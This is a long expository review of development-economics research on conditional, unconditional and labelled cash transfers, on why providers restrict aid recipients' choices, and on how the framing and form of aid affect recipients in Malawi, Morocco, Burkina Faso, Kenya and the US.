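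The results for marriage and pregnancy were the reverse. By the end, 18% of the girls without aid had married and about a quarter had been pregnant. Unconditional cash lowered marriage by 44% and pregnancy by 27%, while conditional cash had no clear effect on either.

This reduction occurred entirely among girls who had left school. Only about 1% of those still enrolled were married, so cash could prevent almost no marriages among them. Among girls who had left school, about half were married in both the group without aid and the conditional group, where leaving school ended the payments. With unconditional cash, about a quarter were married. Conditional cash could delay marriage only by keeping girls in school. It cut dropout by 5.8 percentage points, and since about half of those who leave school marry, that would prevent marriage for roughly 3% of girls, too few to detect.

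Baird and colleagues estimate that 61% of the girls would be in school with unconditional cash, 8% would be in school only with the condition, and 31% would not be in school either way. The condition therefore denied payment to almost four girls for each one it kept in school. Withholding money from girls who had left school reduced the average amount paid per girl by 19%, a saving that would more than cover the cost of monitoring in most programmes.

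The studies they cite from other countries suggest that this is common. Most of the conditional programmes cut dropout by less than half, so families that fail to comply usually outnumber those that keep a child in school because of the condition. The effect on marriage may not hold as widely. In Bangladesh, for instance, the bride's family pays a dowry, so extra money might not delay a wedding and could even bring it forward.

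Many girls in the trial who received unconditional cash had friends in the conditional group and understood that the programme was about education, so the trial was not a perfect test of plain cash. One of them saw the monthly monitoring as a sign of concern rather than simply an intrusion, and said that the managers "cared for the conditional group only".

### A labelled transfer in Morocco

Morocco's education ministry wanted a conditional transfer to keep rural children in primary school. Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues persuaded it to also test a version without the condition. The pilot, Tayssir, paid parents about $8 to $13 a month for each child aged 6 to 15, which came to around 5% of an average household's spending. Their evaluation, *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?* (2015), covered 318 groups of schools and more than 44,000 children.

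In the labelled version, payments did not depend on attendance, but parents had to sign up at the school with the head teacher, who in practice enrolled the child in a class at the same time. The flyer showed pupils at their desks and the words "So that your child's seat is not left empty". In the conditional version, the ministry cancelled a month's payment if the child missed school more than four times.

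The labelled transfer cut dropout over two years by 76%, from 10% of enrolled children to about 2.4%. Among children who had already left school, the share who were back by the end rose from 15% to 27%. Adding an attendance condition brought no gain and reduced the number of children who came back. The labelled transfer to fathers raised the return rate of girls who had left by 11 percentage points, while the conditional transfer to fathers barely raised it. Benhassine and colleagues suggest that the condition may have discouraged parents who doubted that their child could meet it, or that teachers may not have bothered to sign such children up.

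But most parents did not know about the rule. By the end of the second year, about 15% of parents in the conditional areas thought that payments depended on attendance, compared with 12% in the labelled areas. Enrolled pupils typically missed only about one day a month, so few families lost a payment. The payments also came late and in irregular lumps. In a Brazilian programme that Benhassine and colleagues cite, attendance rose after families received a warning and rose further once they began to lose money. The Moroccan trial is therefore weak evidence of what a well-understood condition would add. It also had no group that received plain cash, so we can't separate the effects of the money, the label and the visit to the school.

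In *Heterogeneous treatment effect estimation with high-dimensional data in public policy evaluation*, Rehill and Biddle (2024) reanalysed the Moroccan data to see which children did better or worse in mathematics, searching 1,936 characteristics recorded before the programme began. Disadvantaged children benefited less from either version, and conditions set them back more than they did other children. They describe a similar result from a trial in Kenya, where Heinrich and Knowles compared labelled and conditional transfers for orphans and vulnerable children. Conditions made little difference to most of the sample but harmed the poorest.

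### Which children a condition reaches

The trial by Akresh and colleagues in Burkina Faso comes closer to comparing a condition with cash alone. The researchers randomly assigned 75 villages to conditional cash, unconditional cash or no cash. Village committees handed out the money away from the schools and told families to spend it as they liked. The condition required school-age children to be enrolled and attend more than 90% of the time. The sums were small, about $18 a year for younger children and $35 for older ones. According to school records, only about half of the children were in school at the start, so many families had to change what they were doing to meet the condition, whereas few had to in Morocco.

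Conditional and unconditional cash each raised boys' enrolment by about 22%, and they also had similar effects for children who scored well on a reasoning test. For girls, conditional cash raised enrolment by about 20%, while unconditional cash had no clear effect. Conditional cash also worked better than unconditional cash for children aged seven or eight, those with low test scores and those not in school at the start.

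Akresh and colleagues attribute this to how parents ration schooling. Only about a quarter of households had enrolled all their children, and parents tended to favour boys and more able children. A family can spend a daughter's unconditional payment on her brother's school fees, but it receives a conditional payment for her only if she goes to school.

Conditional payments cost $89 for each extra child enrolled, compared with $194 for unconditional payments, and they remained cheaper when administrative costs were included. Village volunteers kept the cost of checking compliance unusually low. There were few signs that children in either group learned more. According to the World Bank's *Burkina Faso does cash work for the poor*, conditional cash also increased children's preventive clinic visits by more than 40%, and unconditional cash did not have the same effect. Neither kind affected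 schooling in the first year, because the money arrived after school fees were due.

A newer review finds no general advantage for conditions. *Impacts of Cash Transfers in Africa on Education* (2025) cites an analysis of 35 programmes in 25 countries in which cash transfers raised the odds of school enrolment by 36%, with no conclusive difference between conditional and unconditional ones. The review concludes that labels and the timing of payments affect results, while conditions mostly do not. (It also cites a later follow-up in Malawi that found no higher earnings in early adulthood.)

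This is compatible with the findings from Burkina Faso. If a condition matters only for children whose parents would otherwise keep them at home, its average effect will be small wherever most children already attend school. An agency that wants to raise overall enrolment may not need conditions, but one that wants to reach girls whose parents favour their brothers has a better reason to use them.

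### What a label does to people's beliefs

A label can inform people, endorse a choice or put pressure on them. The Moroccan trial has some evidence of each. In areas without the programme, parents expected a girl who finished primary school to earn no more than one who did not. Parents in the programme areas expected a small gain, and the extra income they expected from lower secondary school was twice as large. Benhassine and colleagues think parents still underestimated the value of education, so this change made their expectations more accurate.

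But the flyer contained no facts about wages. Parents probably took the ministry's spending as a sign that education was worth having. This endorsement seems to have corrected their beliefs about education, but they also rated their local school more highly, even though the programme had done nothing to improve it.

Pressure on parents may have contributed to the labelled transfer's effect at first. After a year, about half of the parents in the labelled areas thought that attendance was compulsory, so for them the label acted as a condition, though nobody intended to enforce it. Programme officers then visited households to explain that they only had to sign up. By the end of the second year, over 80% of parents knew that the payment was fixed. Yet the labelled transfer paid to fathers cut dropout by 3.6 percentage points that year, compared with 1.7 in the first.

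A reasonable test of whether a label is manipulative is whether it still works on people who know they can ignore it. The Moroccan label passes as far as fear of losing money is concerned, though some parents may have felt they had to please the head teacher. It would have failed if the ministry had noticed the misunderstanding and left it alone because it was useful. That would have been deception in London and Heidari's sense, since parents would have chosen without knowing one of their options.

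Some labels seem to work without giving people new information. Rehill and Biddle cite a study of Britain's winter fuel payment, in which households spent 41% of the payment on fuel but only 3% of their other income. Presumably they already knew that heating costs money, so this looks like mental accounting again. Such a label takes little agency from recipients, because anyone who would rather buy food can do so. But it is harder to justify than correcting a mistake, since it changes what people do without giving them a reason. It also doesn't always work, as Benhassine and colleagues mention a labelled child benefit in Slovenia that had no such effect.

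### When a condition is worth its cost

Poverty alone doesn't justify attaching a condition to a cash transfer. If parents want to send a child to school but lack the money, cash without conditions solves the problem. Baird and colleagues argue that a government needs another reason, such as that parents are misinformed or impatient, or that schooling benefits people outside the family, and should state which one applies.

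The case for conditions is strongest when parents decide and children bear the consequences. A condition then reduces the parents' control, but it may give a daughter more control over her own life later. This argument holds only if the parents are neglecting her interests, which is plausible in Burkina Faso. In Malawi, Baird and colleagues found no evidence of conflict between girls and their parents over education. Also, if parents refuse to comply, their daughter gets neither the schooling nor the money.

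The school must also be worth attending. *The Unintended Consequences of Conditional Cash Transfers on Learning in Morocco* (Gazeaud and Ricard, 2024) studied the conditional programme that Morocco later ran on a larger scale, comparing municipalities on either side of the poverty rate that decided eligibility. Dropout fell by 41%, but classes grew by 3.6 pupils by the end of primary school, and scores in the final exam fell by 0.12 standard deviations. The programme therefore also harmed the learning of some children who would have been in school anyway.

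If educating a child benefits other people, the public can fairly pay parents to do it, since parents have little reason to take those benefits into account. The transfer is then more like a wage than a gift, and the condition isn't paternalistic. But a wage should partly reflect the cost of the work. For the oldest children in the Moroccan pilot, the payment was only about a third of what a typical working child earned. Many recipients of aid don't have enough to live on without the transfer, so they can't freely turn it down as a better-off family could turn down a poorly paid job.

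Politicians may also need conditions to win taxpayers' support. *The long-term impact of (un)conditional cash transfers on labour market outcomes* (2023), a study of Ecuador, gives this as one of two reasons for conditions, and Baird and colleagues also mention it, but neither study tests it. It justifies a condition only if voters would otherwise cut the programme by more than the families who fail the condition lose. In that case, recipients give up some control to satisfy voters, but they may still have more agency than they would with no transfer.

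Ecuador hardly enforced its conditions, so a rule on paper may be enough to satisfy voters. In research that Baird and colleagues cite, enrolment was higher among families who believed the condition was real. The government got some of the effect of a condition without withholding money, but only because those families were mistaken about the consequences of not complying.

Conditions are a poor way to correct parents' beliefs about schooling. They can get a child into class without changing what the parents think, so the parents may withdraw her as soon as the payments end. Information and honest labels let parents decide for their own reasons. Benhassine and colleagues cite several studies in which parents invested more in education when they learned that it paid more than they had thought. A condition makes more sense if parents have had good information and still choose against the child's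 interests.

An agency could also make only part of the payment conditional. In Malawi, conditional payments of $5 a month improved enrolment as much as larger ones, so an agency offering $10 could perhaps make $5 conditional on attendance and give the other $5 to every family. In the example of 100 families, this would cost $850 a month, and every family would receive something. Baird and colleagues did not test such a mixture, and $5 without conditions might not achieve everything that unconditional cash did. In their trial, the smallest unconditional payments accounted for nearly all of the fall in pregnancies but did not delay marriage. Marriage rates fell by about 1.7 percentage points for each extra dollar a month that parents received.

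## Why providers restrict what recipients can choose

Restrictions usually make aid less valuable to recipients, and goods often cost more to deliver than cash, yet governments in almost every country give a lot of their aid in kind. The economists Currie and Gahvari called this an "enduring puzzle" in their 2008 review, *Transfers in Cash and in Kind*. They thought the leading explanations were paternalism and "interdependent preferences", meaning that the people who pay for aid care about what recipients consume.

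### Motives for restricting aid

A provider may restrict recipients for their own good, because it expects them to choose badly. It may also dislike giving them discretion, whatever they would do with it. Some providers have a fixed view of what aid is for, and believe, for example, that public money for hungry people should buy only food. Some restrictions benefit someone other than the recipient. Food aid creates customers for farmers, and giving goods instead of cash can save the government money if people who could manage without help don't bother to claim them.

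Any of these motives could lead someone to vote for food parcels, but the same evidence won't affect them all equally. Evidence that recipients spend cash sensibly should reassure someone who worries about their welfare. It gives a farm lobby no reason to change its position, and it may not persuade someone who thinks people on benefits haven't earned a choice.

Concern for recipients' welfare doesn't fully explain why providers restrict what recipients can choose. Caspi, Gilman and Rafkin ran online experiments with real stakes, in which people decided whether to provide health care and legal aid to the poor. Of the participants, 73% made choices that don't fit with caring only about recipients' welfare.

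### The food-delivery experiment

Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues (2025), in *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State*, measured the motives separately. They asked 1,997 members of the US public to make decisions for people on SNAP, the American food benefit. Each participant saw a short description and a pixelated photo of one recipient, who would get either groceries or gift cards every month for six months. Participants knew that only one recipient in twenty was real and that, if theirs was real, one of their decisions would take effect.

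A box of groceries cost $55 to $75 to deliver. The gift cards covered a wide range of shops but not groceries, and recipients could use petrol-station cards to buy alcohol, tobacco and lottery tickets. Each decision affected only one recipient, so it could not noticeably help farmers or discourage applicants. Benefits to third parties therefore could not explain the results.

Participants made two kinds of decision, each at eight gift-card values from $0 to $130. In the first, they either imposed the food or let the recipient choose between the food and the cards. A participant's "enforcement price" is the card value at which she stopped imposing food. In the second, she chose either food or cards for the recipient. Her "surrogate price" is the card value at which she switched to cards, which shows how much she thinks the food is worth to him.

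If she trusts only her own judgement and places no value on his freedom, the two prices should be the same. If she wants him to have what he prefers but isn't sure what that is, her enforcement price should be lower, because he knows what he prefers and can choose it if she lets him. A taste for control raises the enforcement price again.

Ambuehl and colleagues turned this into a model. Let $p$ be the value of the cards, $p_r$ the card value at which the recipient himself would switch from food to cards, and $w$ what the participant thinks the food is really worth to him. Leaving random error aside, she imposes food if

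$$A > E\big[(p-w)\,\mathbf{1}(p_r<p)\big].$$

The right-hand side is how much she expects him to gain from having the choice. The term $\mathbf{1}(p_r<p)$ is 1 if he would take the cards and 0 if he would take the food anyway, since the choice then makes no difference. $A$ is the dollar value she places on denying him the choice, and it is negative if she respects his autonomy.

Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to value the box at $30 or $110, and she accepts his valuation. Her surrogate price is then the average, $70. If the cards are worth $60, letting him choose gains him $30 when he values the box at $30, or $15 on average. She should therefore let him choose, even though she would pick the box if she had to decide for him. If she has no taste for control, she should let him choose whenever the cards are worth more than $30.

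### What the participants did

About 80% of participants imposed food when the cards were worth little. Roughly 8% never did, and 13% still did when the cards were worth $130, about twice the cost of the box. When they could split $50 between the recipient and a random taxpayer, 90% gave the recipient more than half, so they were not hostile to recipients.

Participants also took account of what recipients wanted. They raised their surrogate price by about $19 on average when they learned that a recipient valued the food at more than $70, and lowered it by about $14 when they learned that he valued it at less. People this deferential and unsure should mostly have set enforcement prices well below their surrogate prices. About half did set a lower enforcement price, but 40% set the two equal and about 10% set a higher one. Even participants who left recipients no leeway responded strongly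 to information about what recipients wanted.

The model accounts for this with an $A$ of $6.79, meaning that the typical participant would make the recipient up to $6.79 worse off, by her own estimate, to avoid giving him a choice. That is about 10% of what she thought the transfer was worth to him. In the example above, this raises her enforcement price from $30 to about $44. The model also classes about 15% of participants as "absolutists", who insist on food however much the cards are worth.

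Ambuehl and colleagues then simulated what would happen without each motive, with cards worth $65, about the same as the box.

| Simulation | Participants who impose food |
|---|---|
| All motives present | 52.1% |
| No disagreement with recipients about what food is worth | 44.8% |
| No absolutists | 43.9% |
| No taste or distaste for denying a choice | 28.7% |
| Accurate beliefs about what recipients want | 29.2% |

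The taste for denying a choice therefore has by far the largest effect of the three motives. But the study inferred this taste instead of observing it directly, because its model couldn't otherwise explain why so many participants gave recipients so little leeway. Ambuehl and colleagues say they can't tell whether people enjoy control, think recipients are undeserving or feel bound by a social norm.

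Some participants may instead have treated the two kinds of decision as the same question, without working out what a choice would be worth to the recipient. Ambuehl and colleagues did rule out one shortcut, setting both prices at the cost of the box. They also note that $A$ is higher among people who want tighter restrictions on SNAP than among those who want looser ones, which suggests that it captures a real attitude. But it is still $5.52 among those who want looser restrictions, and it would be strange if they wanted control nearly as much as everyone else. The differences between groups are therefore probably more reliable than the overall level.

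Another result casts doubt on a common justification for food aid. Some participants made decisions about a healthy box and others about a box that matched what SNAP recipients typically eat. Participants understood that the healthy box would improve recipients' diets more, but those deciding about it were hardly any more willing to impose it. Vice mattered more to participants than diet did. The researchers told some of them that drinking was common among recipients, and told others that recipients spent half as much on alcohol as the average American adult. Both statements were true, but the average enforcement price was $6 higher among those told that drinking was common.

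Politics made a larger difference. Strong Republicans had an average enforcement price of about $74, compared with $54 for strong Democrats. Participants also set enforcement prices about $4 higher for black recipients than for white ones, a difference that came entirely from conservatives. The $4 gap was borderline statistically significant, but the gap in surrogate prices was slightly larger and much clearer.

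### Mistaken beliefs about recipients

Participants thought the average recipient would need $74.75 in gift cards to give up the food. The 270 SNAP recipients surveyed wanted only $48.10, so participants overestimated the value of the food by more than half. As a result, participants restricted recipients more than they realised. With cards worth $60, they expected their decisions to force food on 13% of recipients who would have preferred the cards, but the actual figure was 32.5%.

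Most participants were richer than the recipients and may have been used to paying more for groceries. They may also have assumed that recipients shared their tastes. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), a pair of experiments on when people restrict others' choices, also found that people's own preferences biased their beliefs about what others wanted. It cites earlier work in which many people chose to inform someone, and few restricted that person's choice, when both options were available. Some providers may therefore restrict choices because they aren't offered a gentler way to help.

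The simulation with accurate beliefs suggests that telling the public what recipients want would remove nearly half of the restrictions at $65. This is probably optimistic, because it assumes people would believe what they were told. Hickman (2023), in *Paternalism, Giving, and Incorrect Beliefs*, planned an experiment in which 600 poor households in rural Kenya would choose between a voucher for local shops and one that excluded alcohol and cigarettes. Half of the households would first learn how many earlier recipients had bought alcohol or cigarettes.

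Hickman (2024), in *Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, reports that most participants restricted transfers to strangers in their community, even at a cost, but they were only half as likely to restrict their own. They greatly overestimated how much people would spend on temptation goods, and receiving information barely changed their beliefs. Participants were extremely poor, so wealth and distance can't be the only reasons for such mistakes.

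Hickman's result suggests that publishing a statistic is not enough. An agency might do better to ask each recipient what he wants, since the American participants responded strongly when they learned about the particular person they were deciding for. The result doesn't show that people with accurate beliefs would keep restricting others, because few participants ended up with accurate beliefs.

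### Thinking less of other people's minds

People may also restrict others because they think them less capable than themselves. *Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself* (Schroeder, Waytz and Epley, 2017) reports nine experiments on how judgements of a person's self-control and ability to plan affect whether people favour "paternalistic" help, such as food or a ban, or "agentic" help, such as cash or information.

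In an online survey of 100 Americans, those who thought poor Kenyans and Ugandans more capable gave more of a small bonus to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash. That was only a correlation, so the next experiment changed how capable recipients seemed. In it, 202 people read about an unnamed African country, described using real statistics about Kenya. Everyone got the same facts, but some read that 14% of the country's people were illiterate and others that 86% were literate. The more flattering wording shifted donations towards GiveDirectly and away from the Red Cross, which was presented as a charity that gives goods, though only by about three cents out of a 25-cent bonus.

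The effect also appeared offline, at a Chicago museum where 518 visitors voted on which charity, GiveDirectly or Oxfam, should receive $1,000. GiveDirectly was chosen by 46% of those who heard recipients described as smart and ambitious, compared with 37% of those who heard them described as illiterate and resigned. This comparison is harder to interpret because the first description also mentioned people who wanted to build businesses, and cash may be more useful for that.

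In four further experiments, people chose between strict policies, such as a dress code, and lenient ones, such as a list of recommended clothes, for themselves and for others. They consistently thought strict policies were more effective for other people than for themselves. For example, employees picked the strict version of an average of 1.7 out of six workplace policies for themselves, 2.3 for colleagues in another division and 3.9 for schoolchildren. They also rated themselves as more capable than their colleagues. But in two of the four experiments, these ratings did not statistically account for the gap between self and others, so people must have other reasons for wanting more freedom than they give others.

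Another experiment surveyed people about anti-obesity policies either just before or just after Thanksgiving dinner. Those surveyed after dinner rated their own self-control lower, and thought smaller portions and a ban on the most calorific dishes would work better on them, than those surveyed before. They also rated calorie labels and health campaigns higher, by almost as much, though that difference could have been due to chance. Overeating may therefore have made people keener on any help with their diet, rather than on restrictions in particular.

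The last experiment tested the reverse, whether restrictions affect how people judge recipients. In it, 210 people read about two refugee families, one of which received cash and the other food and shelter. They judged the family that received goods to be less capable and less likely to spend money wisely. This was partly reasonable, because they had read that a UN official assessed each family before deciding how to help. But the public often does assume that agencies know what they are doing. If people take restrictions as a sign that recipients can't cope, one agency's decision to hand out goods may increase support for further restrictions, even if the agency had another reason, such as shortages in local markets.

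Schroeder and colleagues caution that their results don't show whether people support paternalism too much or too little. Some people overestimate their self-control, and the drug and alcohol emergencies in South Carolina show that worries about cash are sometimes justified.

### The taxpayer's case

A provider with mixed motives and mistaken beliefs may still be entitled to set terms. Bryan Caplan, an economist whom Ambuehl and colleagues quote, defends what he calls "ward paternalism". He argues that people who don't want the government to steer them can live on their own money, but if they ask taxpayers for help, taxpayers may set conditions. The argument seems even stronger for private donors, who could have kept their money.

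Restrictions, like conditions, can be defended on the practical ground that they help to win taxpayers' support, and for restrictions there is some evidence of this. Liscow and Pershing (2022), in *Why Is So Much Redistribution In-Kind and Not in Cash?*, surveyed Americans about a hypothetical transfer that recipients could spend only on necessities. The public overwhelmingly preferred it to cash and would support a larger transfer in this form. People below the poverty line preferred cash, but they appeared to prefer the larger restricted transfer to the smaller cash one. If those are the only alternatives, insisting on cash could make recipients worse off by their own judgment.

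How much larger the transfer must be depends on how badly it fits what recipients want. The food box cost about $65, but the average recipient would have given it up for $48 in gift cards. On those figures, the public would have to spend at least a third more on food than on gift cards to leave the average recipient equally well off. The gap would probably be bigger with cash, which can also buy groceries. *The Freedom to Choose* (Siu, Sterck and Rodgers, 2021) examined a further harm from restrictions in a refugee settlement in Kenya, where some people could spend their transfers only on food. Its findings supported the prediction that refugees would resell food at a loss to get other things, which made them worse off.

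Caplan's argument also depends on people being able to refuse aid, but many recipients need it too much to refuse. Paying for aid gives taxpayers a better claim to decide what their money buys than to decide how recipients live. *The Anti-Paternalistic Case for Basic Income* cites drug tests and promises not to have children as conditions that appear paternalistic, and neither follows simply from wanting public money to buy food.

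The taxpayer's case for restricting choice is weaker when it rests on mistaken beliefs. If a taxpayer wants recipients to have what they value most, but restricts them to food because she overestimates how much they want it, she isn't getting what she wants for her money. Correcting her mistake would help both her and the recipients. This doesn't apply to absolutists, whose view of what aid is for may involve no factual mistake, or to people who don't want recipients to have a choice. A democracy has to take account of what those voters want, but recipients are citizens too, and their wish to choose for themselves should also count.

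The practical argument is harder to dismiss, because it requires only that voters would give less without restrictions. Public opinion is also hard to change. When Liscow and Pershing explained the value of choice to some respondents, support for cash rose, but most people still preferred restrictions.

Providers have some influence over what donors think of recipients, though. In the experiment with the Kenyan statistics, making people sound more capable shifted donations towards cash without reducing the total, while making them sound needier increased the total. The sums were tiny, but the results suggest that a charity can tell donors how much people need help without implying that they can't be trusted with money.

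## Recipients' choice of aid and the way aid is presented

An aid agency that doubts its judgement could ask people what a programme is worth to them and act on their answers. Shapiro's experiment with farm programmes and cash in Kenya tested whether this would make aid work better.

### Giving people what they say they value

The experiment covered 3,008 adults with small plots and modest homes. Each was in line for one of three programmes: farm training, seed and fertiliser, or the 25 chicks with feed. Interviewers asked each person how much cash would leave them as well off as the programme would. A lottery then decided whether that person got the programme or its cost in cash.

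Most people said the programmes were worth far more than they cost.

| Programme | Cost per person | Median stated value | Programme recipients who got what they valued more | Cash recipients who got what they valued more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm training | $15 | $100 | 95% | 4% |
| Seed and fertiliser | $35 or $75 | $100 | 78% | 22% |
| Chicks and feed | $120 | $200 | 62% | 36% |

Simply comparing people who got the option they valued more with people who didn't would therefore be misleading, because the first group mostly got programmes and the second mostly got cash. People who named high values also tended to be wealthier than those who named low ones, and men named higher values than women.

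The lottery gets round both problems. Suppose two farmers each say the chicks are worth $240, and one gets the chicks while the other gets $120. Two more farmers say the chicks are worth $60, and the lottery splits them in the same way. If stated values are a good guide to who benefits, the chicks should do better relative to cash in the first pair than in the second. For the whole sample, Shapiro estimated

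$$y = \alpha + \beta_1 P + \beta_2 P v + \beta_3 v,$$

where $y$ is an outcome such as consumption, $P$ is 1 for people who got a programme and 0 for those who got cash, and $v$ is the stated value of the programme divided by its cost. The term $\alpha$ allows for the size of the transfer, and $\beta_3$ captures whatever else is different about people who name high values. The effect of getting the programme instead of cash is then $\beta_1 + \beta_2 v$, so $\beta_2$ should be positive if people benefit more from programmes they value more.

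About six months later, $\beta_2$ was close to zero. Among people who got a programme, moving from a fairly low valuation (1.25 times the cost) to a fairly high one (6.5 times) added about 13 cents to monthly consumption per person, which averaged about $45. The main estimate rules out a gain of more than 1%, though a version that caps extreme valuations allows for up to 9%. A higher valuation also had no clear effect on food security, assets or sense of autonomy.

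In a simpler test, which only recorded whether people got the option they valued more, getting that option at first appeared to lower felt autonomy by 0.11 standard deviations. But 79% of the people who got it had received a programme. Once Shapiro took account of whether people had received cash, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### Why a better match may not have helped

The stated values may have been poor guides to what people wanted, because nobody had to give anything up to name a high figure and some people may have hoped that enthusiasm would bring them more aid. Shapiro cites two studies in which valuations did predict results. In Malawi, landholders who would accept less money to grow trees kept more of them alive than randomly chosen landholders did. In Ghana, people willing to pay more for a water filter benefited more from having one. Shapiro replies that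 errors in the Kenyan answers would have to be severe to hide an important effect. Even if they were, an agency that relied on the same question would not get better results. It would also tend to favour men, who valued the training about $65 more than otherwise similar women did.

The transfers were also small. A typical household had five members and consumed roughly $225 a month, so the $15 that replaced the training was less than a tenth of that. Everyone in the experiment got either a programme or cash, so the results can't show whether both helped equally or neither helped much. A farmer who wanted chicks but got $120 could buy some, so not getting the preferred form of aid may have mattered little to him.

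Perhaps more importantly, nobody in the experiment chose their aid. A farmer who wanted chicks and got them did so by chance. On Pettit's account, people are free when their preferences control what happens to them, and here their preferences had no influence. The experiment therefore tested whether matching aid to people's stated values improves results, but not what making the choice themselves is worth to them.

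### What cash changed

Cash recipients had about as much consumption, food and assets as people who got programmes that cost the same. The upper limit on their advantage in consumption was about $4.25 per person per month. But they scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on the autonomy index (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). This modest gain would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

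On the individual questions behind this gain, cash recipients were more likely to say that the aid was tailored to their problems and that the organisation treated them as individuals, and less likely to say that it treated them with contempt. There was weaker evidence that they felt more trusted and were less likely to think the organisation had tried to push them towards a particular decision. But they were no more likely to say that they made the important decisions in their own lives, or that the organisation had made them feel in control.

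So cash mainly improved people's opinion of the provider. This is still worth having, and it came with no loss of consumption or assets. But it isn't evidence that a single payment of $15 to $120 gave people more control over their lives. A larger or regular payment might, but we can't tell from this experiment.

The programmes did better than cash on one question, with about 38% of their participants feeling they could ask the organisation for what they needed, compared with about 32% of cash recipients. Programme staff met recipients in person, and trainers later visited those who had chicks, while the cash arrived by phone. Cash gave people more say over how to use the aid, but it may have left them with less access to the people who provided it. An agency that switches to cash might therefore need to set up another way for recipients to reach it.

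### The same money with three messages

Agencies that give cash still have to tell recipients what it is for. In 2017, the psychologist Catherine Thomas, the economist Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave 400 Kenyan shillings, about two days' wages, to each of 565 residents of two poor settlements in Nairobi. Each person heard one of three recorded messages, assigned at random, which are described in the trial's registration, *More Than Money* (Abraham, 2017).

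The first message said that a "Poverty Alleviation Organization" gave financial assistance to help poor people make ends meet. In the second, an organisation promoting individual empowerment said that people know best how to help themselves, and that they might use the money to start a business or take a training course. The third said that people know best how to support each other, and described the money as a way to improve the lives of those they care about. None of the messages restricted how people could spend the money. Unlike the labels on school payments in Morocco, which steered people towards one use, these messages mostly differed in how they portrayed the recipient.

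After answering questions about how they felt, people chose two of six short videos to watch. Two taught business skills, and the other four were comedy, football and a film trailer. Compared with the poverty message, both empowerment messages increased people's confidence that they could reach their goals ("self-efficacy") and their expectations of moving up in society. Only the community message clearly reduced shame about receiving aid ("stigma") and led more people to choose the business videos.

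Thomas suggests that the community message worked because people in crowded, poor settlements can do well only if their neighbours do too. It is hard to argue that people just picked the videos the message hinted at, because the individual message mentioned businesses and job training more directly but had no clear effect on their choices. Still, finding a clear effect for only one message doesn't by itself show that it works better than the other.

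The trial also had no group that received the money without a message, so the poverty message might have done no harm while the community message did some good. The trial therefore can't support the claim in Stanford News' *'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'* that words suggesting neediness had the opposite effect to words conveying dignity. The comparison is still useful because agencies often use the language of need. But the researchers measured the effects in the same session, after people had heard the message twice and answered questions that reinforced it, so we don't know whether the effects would last a week.

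The registration also listed a savings decision as a main outcome, in which people could send back some of their money and receive 50% more two weeks later. The published abstract mentions only the choice of videos, so the effect on behaviour may be narrower than the headline result suggests.

The researchers also checked whether the more respectful messages would discourage donors. In an online survey, 1,400 potential donors said they would give about as much whichever message they read. Together with the tiny differences that Schroeder and colleagues found, this suggests that a charity wouldn't lose much by describing recipients more respectfully.

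### Asking recipients which message will work

A message that works in Nairobi may fail elsewhere. A pilot is the usual way to find out, but small pilots are unreliable. Suppose one message is better than another by 0.3 standard deviations, the effect size the Nairobi trial was designed to detect. If a pilot gave each message to 20 people, the worse message would come out ahead by chance about one time in six.

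Thomas and colleagues tried a cheaper method called "local forecasting". They asked recipients to predict which message would most encourage people in their community to build skills, and compared the predicted ranking with the actual results. The forecasts ranked the messages more accurately than small pilots or recipients' ratings of the messages they had heard.

It makes sense that forecasts would beat ratings, because someone who rates a message reports her own reaction, while someone who makes a forecast can draw on what she knows about many neighbours. *Affirming Dignity in International Development* (Wein, Perrin and Munthali, 2024) summarises later research, which found that even ten people could produce reasonably accurate forecasts and that community members did about as well as academics on matters they knew well. Still, the Nairobi test involved only three messages, which random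 guessing would put in the right order one time in six.

Local forecasting gives recipients some influence, but only over the means. The researchers had already decided to get people to watch business videos, and recipients helped them find the most effective way to do it. A lender could use the same method to find out which slogan would make people borrow more. To increase recipients' agency, an aid organisation would also have to ask them what the message, or the programme, should achieve.

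### Feelings about money and food

IDinsight's *The Dignity Report* (2022) says there is good evidence that cash is more respectful than aid in kind. Many recipients like having the choice. A refugee in Uganda who received unconditional cash said, "I just execute whatever I feel is needed" (IDinsight, *Lessons from an unconditional cash transfer program in a refugee community*). But cash may have a social meaning that makes some people reluctant to accept it.

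Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki (2024), in *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?*, offered aid to 500 people in Kibera, one of the two Nairobi settlements in the message experiment. Most of them often went short of food. Half could collect groceries worth 600 shillings, about twice their average daily income, and half could collect the same amount in cash, described as money for food. Nearly everyone said they wanted the aid, but 87.6% of those offered food collected it, compared with 79.6% of those offered cash.

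The psychologists explain this using the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory of social relationships. People who share food usually belong to the same group and help each other according to need. Money belongs more to trade, where people are supposed to give something of equal value in return. Someone who takes cash from a charity can't do that, so she may feel ashamed.

There is little Kenyan evidence for this explanation. When asked to describe how the offer made them feel about themselves, only 6 of 243 people offered cash used words such as "ashamed" or "guilty", compared with 1 of 238 offered food. Positive words such as "cared for" were more common with food (141 people, compared with 120 for cash). People may have hidden their shame, since the organisation that gave them the aid also asked the question.

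Other factors may also explain why fewer people collected the cash. Nobody told participants before the collection day how much the aid was worth. People who heard about flour, sugar and cooking oil had some idea of what they would get, but "money for food" could have meant a very small amount, and some may have suspected a trick. Food aid was also more familiar. In an earlier survey in Kibera, 56% of people said food aid was more common than cash aid, and 13% said cash aid was more common.

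Kassirer and colleagues then ran four experiments in which Americans imagined going hungry during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants were more willing to accept food than money from a charity, by 0.4 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. In separate experiments, food gave people a stronger sense of belonging, while money made them feel more like a poor and needy person. These feelings statistically accounted for part of the difference in willingness, but this analysis can't prove that they caused it. The responses of people imagining hunger are also weak evidence of how hungry people behave.

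Responses to food and money depended on who gave the aid. When a charity provided it, average willingness was 6.16 for food and 5.53 for money. When the government provided it, average willingness was 6.03 for food and 6.17 for money, and money produced less shame than food. The researchers think that people who have paid taxes see money from the government as something they are owed.

An ethnographic study from South Africa is consistent with this and suggests that food aid can be humiliating too. *COVID‐19's ambiguous parcel* (Ekeland, 2021) describes a township where a local group handed out food parcels after the government failed to provide the support it had promised. Residents risked feeling publicly indebted to people they lived among, a worry that depending on the government did not necessarily cause. Food from a neighbour may therefore be harder to accept than money from the state.

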